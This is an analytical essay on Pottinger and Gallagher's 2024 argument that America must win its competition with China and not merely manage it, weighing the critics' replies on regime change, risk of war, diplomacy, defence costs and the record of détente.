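# "No Substitute for Victory": Pottinger and Gallagher's Case for Winning the Competition with China

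## What did Pottinger and Gallagher argue in 2024, and against whom?

"No Substitute for Victory", an essay by Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, argues, in the words of its subtitle, that "America's Competition With China Must Be Won, Not Managed". Gallagher and Pottinger (2024) announced the essay on 10 April 2024 on the website of Gallagher's House committee. The full text takes up fifteen pages of the May/June issue of Foreign Affairs, *Can China Remake the World?* (2024).

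Both men had worked on China policy in government. Pottinger served under Donald Trump as senior director for Asia on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and military policy, from 2017 to 2019, and then as deputy national security adviser until 2021. Gallagher, a Republican, represented Wisconsin in the House from 2017 to 2024 and chaired the Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The committee held its first hearing on 28 February 2023, according to *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), the Hudson Institute's notice for a talk he later gave on the essay. He was about to leave Congress when the essay came out, which explains the title of Responsible Statecraft's hostile review, *House China hawk lights a match on his way out the door*. He later became head of defense at Palantir, which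 sells data-analysis software to armed forces. The job is relevant to his case for much higher military spending, though he made that case before taking it.

Pottinger and Gallagher argued against managed competition, the Biden administration's approach of competing hard with China while using diplomacy to keep the rivalry from becoming a war. They thought it repeated the mistake of détente, the US policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. They had fewer complaints about Biden's export controls and wanted more of these rules, which ban or require a license for the sale of certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers.

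In the same issue of Foreign Affairs, Elizabeth Economy, who had advised Biden's Commerce Department on China until 2023, also wrote of winning a long-term competition. She held that stabilising relations in the near term would help the United States win, whereas Pottinger and Gallagher thought Washington was losing by seeking stability.

### The case against Biden's diplomacy

Pottinger and Gallagher begin by giving Biden credit. He kept Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods and renewed, with adjustments, Trump's orders against investment in companies tied to the Chinese military. In October 2022 he greatly widened the controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also brought allies closer together through the first summits of the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan), three-way meetings with Japan and South Korea, and AUKUS, a defence pact with Australia and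 the United Kingdom.

Pottinger and Gallagher say the trouble started with Ukraine. Vladimir Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, signed a "no limits" pact less than three weeks before Russia invaded. Biden then warned Xi of sweeping sanctions if China gave Moscow "material support". Xi, they write, then sent semiconductors, unarmed drones and gunpowder, and China bought large amounts of Russian oil. They argue that by early 2023 it was time to punish Beijing for this, and they accuse Biden of doing the opposite.

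Pottinger and Gallagher support the charge with three episodes. In February 2023 a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, and they say the administration had planned to let it pass without telling the public until political pressure forced Biden to act. In June leaks revealed that China was planning a joint military training base in Cuba and already had a listening post there. A National Security Council spokesperson called reports of the listening post inaccurate, and another official then played them down as "not a new development". Between May and August, five cabinet-level officials travelled to China. Pottinger and Gallagher dwell on the seating at one of the meetings, where Xi placed Secretary of State Antony Blinken off to the side and spoke from the head of the table, though he had sat companionably beside Bill Gates a few days earlier.

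The administration credited the visits with a promise to resume talks between the two militaries, a new dialogue on artificial intelligence, and some cooperation against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Pottinger and Gallagher considered these gains slight because China had itself broken off the military talks and Chinese companies supplied most of the chemicals.

Rush Doshi, who had recently left his post as the National Security Council's deputy senior director for China and Taiwan, defended the administration. His reply opens *What Does America Want From China?*, an exchange by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues that Foreign Affairs printed that summer. He wrote that officials immediately limited what the balloon could observe, planned a safe shoot-down and studied it in the meantime. On Cuba, he wrote that the details were murky and that the administration had been working against Chinese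 overseas bases since its first weeks. Neither answer fully addresses the accusation, because Doshi does not deny that officials meant to keep quiet about the balloon and does not address the spokesperson's statement on Cuba.

His reply to the larger claim, that talking made Washington softer, is stronger. He points out that over the year of intensified diplomacy, the administration tightened the chip controls, began screening American investment in China, raised tariffs and signed the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. Pottinger and Gallagher concede part of this. They praise the August 2023 order on outbound investment as a step in the right direction, and Biden issued it the same month the run of cabinet visits ended. So the visits may have made the United States look like a supplicant, as Pottinger and Gallagher say, but they did not stop it from adding restrictions.

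### A cold war already under way, and what winning it means

Pottinger and Gallagher argue that China's leaders are already waging a cold war, whatever Washington calls it. This is their answer to critics who would accuse them of wanting a new one. They cite China's backing for Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela, a nuclear arsenal that has more than doubled since 2020, and a build-up of conventional forces faster than any country's since the Second World War. They also cite a 2014 text in which Xi describes a "smokeless battlefield" of ideology on which China must win completely.

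Pottinger and Gallagher conclude that if the struggle exists, denying it makes a shooting war more likely, both because Americans will think they can relax and because Chinese leaders will think the United States would rather conciliate. They consider it safer to speak plainly and accept higher tension in the short run.

Pottinger and Gallagher define victory in two parts. First, China's rulers would "give up trying to prevail" over the United States and its friends in a hot or cold war. Second, the Chinese people, from the elite down, would "find inspiration to explore new models of development and governance" that depend less on repression at home and hostility abroad. Near the end of the essay, they go further and speak of a China "free from communist dictatorship", with Taiwan as the example, but add, "This does not mean forcible regime change, subversion, or war." Whether those two statements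 are consistent became the main dispute between them and their critics.

The printed text of "No Substitute for Victory" calls for "intensive diplomacy" with Beijing, but only from a position of strength that both governments recognise. Pottinger and Gallagher wanted the United States to rearm before talks, as they believe it did under Ronald Reagan. Responsible Statecraft reported that they wanted to suspend dialogue, but they did not propose this.

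### Rearm, reduce, recruit

Pottinger and Gallagher's practical programme has three parts, the first of which is to rearm. They want the United States to raise defence spending from about 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) to "four or even five percent". It would also spend an additional $20 billion a year for five years on deterring an attack on Taiwan, ideally through a separate "deterrence fund" under the secretary of defense, who would give the money to the projects that best served the island's defence. The first priority would be production lines for long-range missiles that can hit ships and aircraft. Pottinger and Gallagher also suggest hiding missile launchers in commercial shipping containers and buying kits that turn ordinary 500-pound bombs into guided cruise missiles. To keep forces close enough to fight, they want more access to allied bases, stronger protection for those bases,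 and fuel and ammunition stored across the Pacific in advance.

Pottinger and Gallagher want to reduce China's economic leverage by having Congress repeal its permanent normal trade relations status, which gives Chinese goods access to the American market on generous terms. Chinese goods would instead face a separate American tariff schedule, with rates that rise gradually on products important to security and competitiveness. Pottinger and Gallagher expect retaliation, and they would spend the tariff revenue on compensating American exporters and building up supply chains. They do not estimate the revenue or the damage, so a reader cannot tell whether the revenue would cover the damage. They also want tighter limits on technology sales and investment.

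Pottinger and Gallagher want the United States to recruit both countries and people. Washington would sign trade agreements with the United Kingdom and Taiwan, a better one with Japan, and a digital trade pact for the Indo-Pacific. It would also change the EB-5 programme, which gives about 10,000 visas a year to foreigners who invest hundreds of thousands of dollars in American businesses, and which they call rife with fraud. Those visas would become work permits for citizens of partner countries with advanced degrees in fields that matter to defence. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would recruit harder and study the CCP more closely. Pottinger and Gallagher also see a part for ordinary Americans. They like the phrase "cold war" partly because it gives people a way to judge private decisions, such as whether a company should open a sensitive laboratory in China or whether to download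 TikTok.

Besides these three, Pottinger and Gallagher propose a campaign over information. They want "blowing holes in" the Great Firewall, as outsiders call China's internet censorship system, to become as central to American policy as the Berlin Wall was to Reagan's. The United States would get more truthful information into China and help Chinese citizens communicate with one another securely. Building on their claim about candour, they argue that the CCP most wants the West to stay silent about human rights, Taiwan and the West's own beliefs. But this is the least developed of their proposals. They name no agency, technology or budget for it, while for missiles they specify even the type of bomb kit.

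### What the rearmament would cost

When the essay appeared, the latest official estimate of US GDP was $27.96 trillion a year, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter and Year 2023 (Third Estimate)*.

| Defence spending as a share of GDP | Dollars per year | Increase over 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (roughly the level in 2024) | $839 billion | none |
| 4% | $1,118 billion | $280 billion (33%) |
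| 5% | $1,398 billion | $559 billion (67%) |
| 6% | $1,678 billion | $839 billion (100%) |

Actual spending was slightly lower than the figure in the first row, at $805 billion, or 3.0% of that fiscal year's GDP (Ready, Salazar and Verboon, 2024, *The Federal Budget in Fiscal Year 2023*).

Doshi wrote that Pottinger and Gallagher wanted to "effectively double the defense budget", but their range of 4% to 5% of GDP was one-third to two-thirds above the existing 3%. Doubling would take 6%. Their proposal also falls short of doubling if the budget is measured by the sums Congress authorises in a year instead of the money spent. That measure stood at 3.3% of GDP in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Recent Fiscal Spending Projections* (2025).

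Doshi's remark could be defended in two ways. The first is to compare 5% of GDP with projected spending. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2024), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), projected that defence would fall to 2.5% of GDP by 2034, which is half of 5%. The second is to use dollars unadjusted for inflation and assume a gradual rise. On CBO's growth path, 5% of GDP would reach twice the 2024 budget in about 2028. Doshi mentioned neither qualification, and most readers would have taken him to mean the budget at the time.

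Even so, the sums are very large. Pottinger and Gallagher call 4 or 5% of GDP the low end of Cold War spending, and CBO's average of 4.2% for 1974 to 2023, mostly after the Cold War, suggests that at least the 4% figure is not extravagant by historical standards. But the federal deficit for 2024 was already heading for 5.6% of GDP, and their plan would add one or two points unless Congress raised taxes or cut something else. They do not say which they would choose. Paul Heer, a former chief East Asia analyst for the US intelligence community who also took part in the exchange, objected that the money might never materialise.

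Two years later, the 5% figure had powerful supporters. Lopez (2026), in *$1.5 trillion budget request prioritizes service members, modernization*, reported for the Pentagon that the Trump administration had asked in April 2026 for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, the largest request in history. The chairmen of the two armed services committees said it would drive the country toward spending 5% of GDP on defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump to propose $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026). About $350 billion of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Heer's doubt about the money was reasonable, however, because Congress moved more slowly. In mid-August Daniels (2026), in *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, found that Congress had not yet enacted any defence funding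 for the year. The main spending bill comes to $1.07 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee called that the largest annual investment of its kind in real terms but complained that it still left defence at only 3.22% of GDP.

The deterrence fund is a far smaller request. It would cost $100 billion over five years, and each year's $20 billion equals about 2.5% of US defence spending in 2023. Doshi called the idea "genuinely novel" and more achievable than the larger increase. He thought it could speed up the purchase of long-range missiles and advanced mines, and would complement Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field thousands of unmanned systems within two years.

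He also called it "sound" to keep American investment funds out of blacklisted Chinese companies and to recruit Asia specialists and technologists into government. He described much of the rest as already under way, including wider access to bases in the Pacific, hardened facilities, stockpiled supplies, containerised weapons and the bomb kits. He did not respond to three of the more disruptive proposals: ending normal trade relations, taking over the investor visas and breaking through the Great Firewall.

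## Why did supporters of managed competition reject the goal of victory?

Doshi and other supporters of managed competition accepted much of what Pottinger and Gallagher wanted to buy, build and restrict, but they objected to the goal of victory. Some took victory to mean regime change, the replacement of Communist Party rule. They also thought that seeking victory would make war more likely. And they defended the diplomacy that Pottinger and Gallagher had attacked, because they believed it helps the United States compete. These objections are independent, and some are stronger than others.

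### Does victory mean regime change?

Pottinger and Gallagher disavowed "forcible regime change" while looking forward to a China "free from communist dictatorship". Doshi pointed out that they also called a China that resembles Taiwan politically "the only workable destination", which makes political change sound like a requirement.

In an interview that CNN (2024) broadcast on 28 April, weeks after the essay was published, the host, Fareed Zakaria, told Pottinger that the essay called for regime change. Pottinger said that it did not do so explicitly, but that an effective strategy "might naturally lead to some form of regime collapse". He said that the Chinese people would drive the collapse, along with party members alarmed at where Xi was taking the country. He had in mind George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union and expected its system to fail from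 within, and he contrasted Kennan's approach with the invasion of Iraq.

Pottinger was more careful in June, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024). He said the United States would win when Chinese leaders were persuaded that they could not win a hot war or a cold one. This might lead to a different form of government, he said, but he and Gallagher had not been calling for regime change. Bonny Lin, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, thanked him for the clarification. She thought changing China's domestic politics was much harder than changing how it acts abroad.

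Pottinger's position is consistent if hoping for an outcome, expecting it and pursuing it are different policies, and in principle they are. His critics Weiss and Steinberg write in *The Perils of Estrangement* that they too hope the Chinese people will enjoy more freedom one day. Kennan expected the Soviet system to decay and planned accordingly. A government pursues regime change when it chooses measures to bring down the other side's rulers and keeps those measures in place until the rulers fall.

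One way to tell which policy Pottinger and Gallagher favour is to ask what Washington should do if China stayed communist but stopped threatening Taiwan and supplying Russia. If victory means that China's rulers give up trying to prevail, as the first half of their definition says, the United States would have won and could relax. If the only workable outcome is a China like Taiwan, the United States would have to keep competing. Pottinger's answer in June points to the first reading. So do most of the measures in the essay, since missiles and hardened bases are useful against a rival with any political system. The campaign to break through China's internet censorship is the exception, because it targets the party's control at home.

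Chinese leaders probably would not notice these distinctions. In the summer of 2024, the host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *America's China Strategy, With Rush Doshi* remarked that the Chinese had read the essay as a call for the party's collapse, and Doshi agreed. In print, Doshi had accused Pottinger and Gallagher of wanting to wait for the party to collapse, but on the podcast he said it was unclear whether they had argued for this. If a specialist who had debated them in print could not settle the question, a suspicious official in Beijing would probably assume that they wanted the party to collapse. The official could also cite a 2020 speech, which Heer recalled, in which Pottinger, then in the White House, suggested that China might benefit from more populism, which sometimes pitches a remote elite "overboard".

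The 1990s are a better test, because American policy was friendly then. Politicians argued for admitting China to the World Trade Organization partly on the grounds that trade would undermine party rule. Doshi said on the podcast that Chinese leaders already saw the United States as a threat to the party and that Washington "didn't exactly disabuse them of that notion". So the hope of political change did nothing to calm them even when it came with open markets, and it would alarm them more if it came with tariffs and rearmament.

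But this history is also a problem for Doshi, because if Chinese leaders assume hostility whatever Americans do, Washington gains little by dropping the word "victory". Pottinger and Gallagher make this point in their reply to Doshi and colleagues, quoting his book *The Long Game* on how China's sense of an existential threat persisted through decades of largely welcoming American policy. Doshi answered on the podcast that the Chinese view of the United States is dark but "can always get darker". That is plausible, though he did not say how to measure it.

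### Would seeking victory make war more likely?

Doshi argues that China and the United States can compete for influence for decades without either government expecting to be destroyed, but that an explicit US policy of ending party rule would make China's leaders fear for their survival. Facing total defeat, they would have "little reason to exercise restraint", and any clash, over Taiwan for instance, could escalate without limit. The United States could announce the goal immediately but would need years to build missile production lines, so a crisis could come before it had taken the steps that Pottinger and Gallagher themselves recommend. Doshi adds that success would not guarantee a safer world, since the end of communist rule in Russia eventually led to Putin's rule.

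The objection about timing is the hardest for Pottinger and Gallagher to answer, because it relies on their own premise that American forces are too weak. They reply that a large increase in defence spending at the start of Biden's term might have prevented much of the trouble that followed. That may be true, but a president who adopted their goal in 2024 or later would still have to get through the years between announcing it and having the weapons.

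Jessica Chen Weiss, a Cornell professor who had served on the State Department's policy planning staff, and James Steinberg, a deputy secretary of state under Barack Obama, were harsher. They compared the essay to "rollback", the 1950s idea that the United States should remove existing communist governments instead of merely stopping communism from spreading. Rollback, they wrote, took the superpowers to the edge of nuclear war. They asked why anyone should expect China's nuclear-armed leaders to "go down without a fight". They also expected outside pressure to help the party at home by letting it appeal to nationalism. The comparison suits the essay's language better than its programme, which contains no plan to arm rebels or detach territory from China. Still, the danger Weiss and Steinberg describe comes from what Chinese leaders believe about American aims, and the essay's language can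 affect those beliefs.

Weiss and Steinberg also argued that the public was against a cold war. They cited a 2023 survey for two nonprofits, Foreign Policy for America and National Security Action, in which 87% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted leaders to focus more on avoiding a military conflict than on preparing for one. That question is a poor test of the essay, because Pottinger and Gallagher think that preparing for a war is how to avoid one. In the same survey, only 21% of voters called China an enemy, while 76% called it a competitor. Doshi, moderating a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed to an April 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which countering Chinese influence ranked only seventh among long-term foreign policy priorities. Pottinger answered with other Pew figures, saying that 81% of Americans viewed China unfavourably and about half thought it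 the greatest threat to the country. Americans seem to distrust China without wanting to organise their foreign policy around it, so neither side has a mandate.

Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, gave the administration's view on 12 June 2024, when he was asked about the essay at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. According to Radio Free Asia's *US doesn’t want ‘regime change’ in China, diplomat says*, he called trying to topple the Communist Party "reckless and likely unproductive". With wars in Ukraine and Gaza and famine in Africa, he saw no sense in also trying to bring down the world's other leading power. He added that Washington had for years overestimated its ability to influence Chinese foreign policy, and that a government without communists might be no easier to deal with. Pottinger and Gallagher say they do not propose toppling the party, but Campbell's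 doubts about American influence still apply to their goal, because the second half of their definition of victory depends on what the Chinese people decide to do.

Pottinger and Gallagher draw the opposite conclusion about risk, writing of Marxist-Leninist dictatorships that "the more comfortable they are, the more aggressive they become". They take the idea from Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia who worked on Reagan's National Security Council. In *Survival Is Not Enough* (1984), Pipes argued that the Soviet government would become less aggressive only through "failures and worries about its ability to govern effectively", and never from feeling more secure. Pottinger and Gallagher conclude that Washington should do nothing to strengthen the Chinese Communist Party or give it time to escape its economic troubles. Like Pipes, they call this letting communism "subvert itself".

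At the Council on Foreign Relations, Pottinger gave a version of the argument that does not depend on communism. He said historians of the last four or five centuries have found that aggressors tend to be wildly optimistic just before they attack. Anything that made Xi doubt his timing would therefore help keep the peace.

The Pipes argument weakens Pottinger and Gallagher's disavowal of regime change. They want party leaders to worry about their ability to govern, because they think this worry will make China less dangerous. They may not be aiming at collapse, but they are deliberately accepting a greater chance of it. A Chinese leader who read their reply would have good reason to see a threat to his rule.

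Pipes and Doshi can both sound right because they wrote about different causes. Pipes wrote about how strong and confident a dictatorship feels, and Doshi about what its leaders think a rival intends to do to them. Testing Pipes's claim would mean comparing years when China's economy and leadership were in trouble with years when they were doing well, to see whether China put less pressure on its neighbours in the bad years. Testing Doshi's would mean comparing similar American measures taken with and without talk of defeating the party, to see whether the talk made the Chinese response harsher. Records of how Chinese leaders reasoned during a crisis would be better evidence than either comparison, but outsiders seldom see them.

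The evidence available in 2024 gave Pipes little support. China's economy had slowed badly, yet Pottinger said that Beijing had become more aggressive over the previous year and had "tripled down" on its help for Russia. He blamed Biden's diplomacy for signalling weakness. He may be right, but that would mean American conduct explains the aggression and Chinese hardship did not prevent it. Asked whether Xi was growing pessimistic, Lin said that Chinese officials were talking more about economic headwinds but that she saw no change in their long-term goals or major actions.

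Doshi gives Pottinger and Gallagher more support. On the podcast he said that Chinese strategy has depended mainly on how powerful and how threatening China's leaders think the United States is. They became more assertive after the 2008 financial crisis because they believed American power was declining. He also suggested that a China convinced it is rising might be more dangerous than one past its peak. This supports rearmament, which would make the United States look stronger, but not announcing that the party must go, which would make the United States look more threatening before it looked stronger. On this evidence, Washington would do best to adopt most of Pottinger and Gallagher's military programme and say much less about how the contest should end.

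### Does diplomacy help the United States compete?

Doshi defends a kind of diplomacy he calls tactical reassurance, in which American officials tell their Chinese counterparts what a particular measure does and does not cover. They meet face to face to correct misreadings quickly, and they look for ways for both governments to back out of a confrontation. They do not expect to resolve the underlying disputes, a more ambitious aim that Doshi calls strategic reassurance and thinks unlikely to succeed.

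He said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that this should lead to more competition, because a relationship can take only so much strain before it breaks down completely. When officials explain that a new tariff or control is limited and could have gone further, the relationship can take more strain. Washington can then take measures that would otherwise have been too dangerous.

Doshi draws his evidence from relations under Biden, which he divides into three periods. The first, from the inauguration, was acrimonious. The second was worse. It included Russia's invasion of Ukraine, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and then the balloon, after which the two governments stopped communicating. The third began in 2023, when Biden's national security adviser met China's top diplomat in Vienna. The cabinet visits followed, and in November Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California.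 Doshi says the United States arguably took more competitive steps in this third period than in the first two combined, even though relations were at their best.

It is less clear that the diplomacy made those steps possible. Biden's chip controls of October 2022 came in the second period, when relations were bad, so Washington could evidently take a major step without much reassurance. Xi also had his own reasons for wanting calm in 2023. Weiss and Steinberg themselves credit China's economic troubles and American efforts to become more competitive with opening a "window" for more stable relations. Pottinger and Gallagher treated this as an unwitting concession to Pipes.

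Pottinger is less hostile to talking with China than his critics sometimes suggest. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he was "strongly in favor" of the president speaking frequently to Xi. He argued that only Xi can make important decisions in the Chinese system, and that the officials around Xi are too afraid of a purge to bring him unwelcome news. But he called it naive to send five cabinet members in the hope of coaxing China into cooperating. Doshi answered that the visits were meant to explain that American measures had limits and were not designed to destroy the party, and were never meant to change China.

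So both men value talks as a way of getting accurate information to the other side, but they disagree about whom to tell. Pottinger has a point, since an assurance to a Chinese minister does little good if the minister dares not repeat it accurately. But Doshi says the lower-level meetings led to the Woodside summit, and presidents rarely hold a summit without such preparation. Doshi also conceded on the podcast that the Chinese are less interested than Americans in "guardrails", the agreed habits and channels that keep a crisis from getting out of hand. His host mentioned that the Chinese had recently called off a meeting on nuclear weapons. Doshi still thought it worth explaining American policy, even when the other side explains little in return.

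Supporters of managed competition also claim that diplomacy keeps the support of allies. Lin argued that neither the United States nor its allies want a hot war, and that the harder Washington pushes China, the more allies it may lose. Campbell, drawing on his years in Asian diplomacy, said that allies across the region would be "highly critical" of a policy of regime change and might reconsider their support. This is a serious difficulty for Pottinger and Gallagher, whose plan needs allied bases and trade agreements. But it is an argument against openly declaring the aim of ending party rule, not against strength. Lin partly agreed with Pottinger about the need for strength. She thought that the United States and its allies needed a significant advantage over China, because rough equality would leave Beijing freer to act.

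### Does China policy need an end state?

Pottinger and Gallagher found more agreement with their complaint that managed competition has no end point. In *The Case Against the China Consensus*, Weiss (2024) acknowledged that the lack of clear measures of success left Biden's policy open to partisan attack. The following month the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Defining Success*, a collection edited by Blanchette and McElwee. In it, more than 20 specialists consider whether China policy needs an "end state", a defined condition that would count as success.

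One contributor, Susan Shirk, ran China policy at the State Department from 1997 to 2000. In *Concrete Goals and Strategic Bargaining with China*, Shirk (2024) calls managed competition "overly vague". She argues that nobody can tell how well it is going, and that it gives China no reason to hold back because it sets no limit on future tariffs or sanctions. Doshi makes a similar criticism of victory. But Shirk also rejects victory as a goal, and expects that Americans will have to live with party rule for the foreseeable future. She wants Washington to name specific things China should do and offer something in return for each. For example, the United States would lift its sanctions on Xinjiang if China let the Red Cross or a similar body confirm that the camps there had closed and that work in the region was voluntary. It would loosen its technology controls if China eased its military intimidation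 of its neighbours.

Shirk agrees with Pottinger and Gallagher that Xi's troubles at home give the United States leverage. She would use it to strike bargains, while they fear that a bargain would let him recover. Her own example is the war in Ukraine. She credits Biden's direct warning to Xi with keeping lethal Chinese weapons out of the war, but the warning did not stop China from helping to rebuild Russia's arms industry. Pottinger and Gallagher cite the same episode as a case of Xi crossing a red line with little punishment. Shirk concludes that the United States and Europe will now have to threaten more and offer more, and she would turn to denying and degrading China only if sustained bargaining failed.

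Doshi would define success by American interests: an Indo-Pacific that no single power dominates, American leadership in the economy and technology, and a region where democracies can flourish. He thinks policy goes wrong when Americans aim for a particular kind of Chinese government or relationship with China. He finds it ironic that Pottinger and Gallagher want a more liberal China, as did the architects of engagement, the policy of drawing China into the world economy from the 1990s on. Conservatives have also noticed this precedent. In *The China ‘End State’ Question*, an essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute, Feith calls the goal of liberalising China through trade clear, compelling and "egregiously wrong".

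A government can therefore have an end state and still fail, if it cannot bring that end state about. The interests Doshi set out avoid this problem, but they are conditions to maintain year after year, so they do not provide the end point that Pottinger and Gallagher asked for. Cooper (2024), of the American Enterprise Institute, proposed aiming for security in the short term and setting out a vision of success for the long term. He thought that neither regime change nor the opposite extreme, in which the two countries adapt to each other and evolve together, could win lasting bipartisan support.

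Neither side in the 2024 debate got the policy it wanted. According to Foreign Affairs' *What Does China Want?* (2026), by September 2026 Donald Trump seemed much more interested in making deals with China than in the hard line of his first term, and he was expecting Xi in Washington that month. Many analysts were dismayed, but Weiss saw an opening for a more sensible approach. The goal of U.S. policy was still unsettled. In April, Steinberg had chaired a discussion at Johns Hopkins University on what the United States wants, and the first speaker, Matt Duss of the Center for International Policy, said the country "does not know what it wants" (Kuo, *The China Debate We're Not Having*, 2026).

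## Did détente fail with the Soviet Union, and could it work with China?

Pottinger and Gallagher want Washington to repeat what they think worked against the Soviet Union. In their account, détente failed in the 1970s and pressure succeeded in the 1980s. Their critics agree with them about most of the events but dispute which policy deserves the credit and whether China resembles the Soviet Union enough for either policy to apply.

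### From Nixon to Reagan

Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger began détente, and Kissinger continued it under Gerald Ford. According to "No Substitute for Victory", they hoped to draw Moscow into a stable balance of power by mixing pressure with rewards and playing down ideology. They also hoped trade would discourage Soviet aggression by giving Moscow more to lose. Meanwhile, Washington cut defence spending and muted its criticism of Soviet human rights abuses.

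Soviet leaders kept expanding their influence despite détente. They gave no warning of Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973, helped communists in Angola, Portugal and Vietnam, and built up their nuclear and conventional forces. Pottinger and Gallagher quote the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought Moscow might have seen détente as a way to keep the West complacent while Soviet forces caught up.

Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 and tried to keep arms control separate from disputes over Soviet behaviour elsewhere. Pottinger and Gallagher say he suffered setbacks on both. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente*, a conservative critique, lists Soviet gains in his first year and a half, including heavy military support for Ethiopia against Somalia and a coup that installed a pro-Soviet government in Afghanistan. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, placed the turning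 point in 1978, when Moscow sponsored thousands of Cuban soldiers fighting for Ethiopia. Brzezinski called the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the next year "the final nail in the coffin" for arms control talks. Congress never ratified SALT II, the treaty Carter had negotiated.

Pottinger and Gallagher's main lesson from Reagan is that pressure should come before negotiation. He first rebuilt American forces, denounced the Soviet system and tried to weaken its economy. He negotiated in earnest only when the United States was stronger and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. Pottinger and Gallagher trace this policy directly back to NSC-68, a 1950 Truman administration paper that wanted American policy to foster a fundamental change in the Soviet system. Reagan's 1983 order, National Security Decision Directive 75, called for "internal pressure on the USSR to weaken the sources of Soviet imperialism".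 They conclude that détente was the aberration in Cold War strategy. Adapting the 1983 wording for China, they argue that Washington should "weaken the sources of CCP imperialism" and hold out for a less hostile leader.

These precedents are hard to reconcile with Pottinger and Gallagher's disavowal of regime change, since both documents sought to change the Soviet system itself. They also suggest that pressure came first and negotiation followed, but the 1983 directive listed both two years before Gorbachev took over. The larger difficulty is that Washington did not choose Gorbachev. Pottinger and Gallagher believe American pressure made Soviet leaders doubt their system, yet they also say that Reagan needed a Soviet leader with whom he could make progress. If Xi's successor resembles Xi, the tense first phase of their strategy could last for decades.

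### Did détente buy time?

Heer answered this history by citing Niall Ferguson, a historian and biographer of Kissinger. In *Kissinger and the True Meaning of Détente* (2024), Ferguson argues that Kissinger wanted to keep the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war, and never expected friendship with Moscow. Kissinger used "linkage", tying things the Soviets wanted, such as American technology, to things Washington wanted, such as help getting out of Vietnam. He was also prepared to resist Soviet expansion, from the Middle East to southern Africa.

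Ferguson agrees with Pottinger and Gallagher that the Soviets were insincere. He cites a 1971 report to the Politburo, the Soviet party's top body, which recommended using Washington's interest in negotiations to advance Soviet aims. But he thinks Kissinger assumed this and had no better choice. The United States could not defeat North Vietnam, its economy could not support higher defence spending, and Americans were bitterly divided. Ferguson concludes that détente "worked", lowering the risk of war while the country recovered.

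He points to the fact that there were fewer armed conflicts involving states between 1969 and 1977 than in the years just before or after. He also notes that the Soviets led in the explosive power of their land-based missiles, but in 1977 the United States still had five times as many submarine-launched missiles and eleven times as many nuclear weapons carried by bombers. The American economy went on to innovate in ways the Soviet economy could not. And Soviet leaders, emboldened by their successes in the Third World, made a series of costly interventions, the last of them in Afghanistan.

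Kissinger blamed Congress for much of what went wrong with détente. TIME's *THE DETENTE DILEMMA* reports that he wrote in his memoirs that quiet diplomacy had raised Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union from 400 people in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973. Senator Henry Jackson then held up a trade deal to demand 100,000, and, by Ferguson's account, emigration fell. Kissinger complained that Watergate and his opponents in Congress had taken away the carrot and that "we were not given a bigger stick either". Congress also refused to keep funding the defence of South Vietnam or the anti-communist side in Angola.

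Pottinger and Gallagher charge that conciliation invited Soviet aggression. Moscow may have advanced in Angola for that reason, or because Congress would not pay to stop it. A president who wanted to follow Reagan's policy in 1975 would have faced the same Congress. Melvyn Leffler, a historian at the University of Virginia, gives a more mixed verdict than Ferguson. He thinks Nixon and Kissinger improvised skillfully in a period of perceived decline, but never closed the gap between American commitments and the resources to meet them if détente faltered, "as eventually it did".

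Ferguson's case depends partly on hindsight. Kissinger did not plan for the Soviets to ruin themselves in Afghanistan, and gaining time through détente brought suffering to Angolans and Cambodians. Ferguson concedes that the strategy "perhaps required too many callous sacrifices". He is more persuasive about Reagan, who cut nuclear weapons by more than Kissinger thought prudent. In 1987 Nixon and Kissinger publicly warned that Reagan's deal with Gorbachev on intermediate-range missiles went too far. Ferguson calls this détente in all but name, while Pottinger and Gallagher call it the reward for getting strong first, and both descriptions fit the facts.

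Kissinger could accept delay because he believed time was on America's side. In a 1976 speech he said of economic competition with the Soviets that "we won it long ago". Few Americans would say that about China. Ferguson writes that the balance of power is much more favourable to Beijing than it ever was to Moscow, and he takes this as a reason to avoid a confrontation the United States might lose. But it is also a reason to worry about delay, since China may use the time better than the Soviets did. Kissinger could also use better relations with China as leverage over Moscow, whereas today China and Russia are close partners.

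### How hostile is China?

In his reply to Pottinger and Gallagher, Heer says he thinks their essay misjudges what China wants. He grants that Beijing pursues power, wealth and influence "ruthlessly and relentlessly", but denies that it wants to break up the West or impose its own system on the world. He says Beijing would find doing so destabilising, ruinously expensive and probably impossible. Pottinger and Gallagher quote a 2021 speech in which Xi described the world as chaotic and said that time was on China's side. Heer takes Xi to mean that the trends favour China despite the chaos.

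Pottinger and Gallagher also disagreed with Heer about a remark Xi made to Putin as he left the Kremlin in March 2023. In the familiar English version, Xi said that the world was seeing changes unlike any in a hundred years and that "we are the ones driving these changes together". Heer pointed out that this was an English translation of a Russian translation of an impromptu comment in Chinese. He thought the remark was offhand or even garbled, because Chinese officials usually describe such changes as the result of historical forces that bring danger as well as opportunity. Pottinger and Gallagher replied that they had checked the recording and that the Mandarin matched their interpretation.

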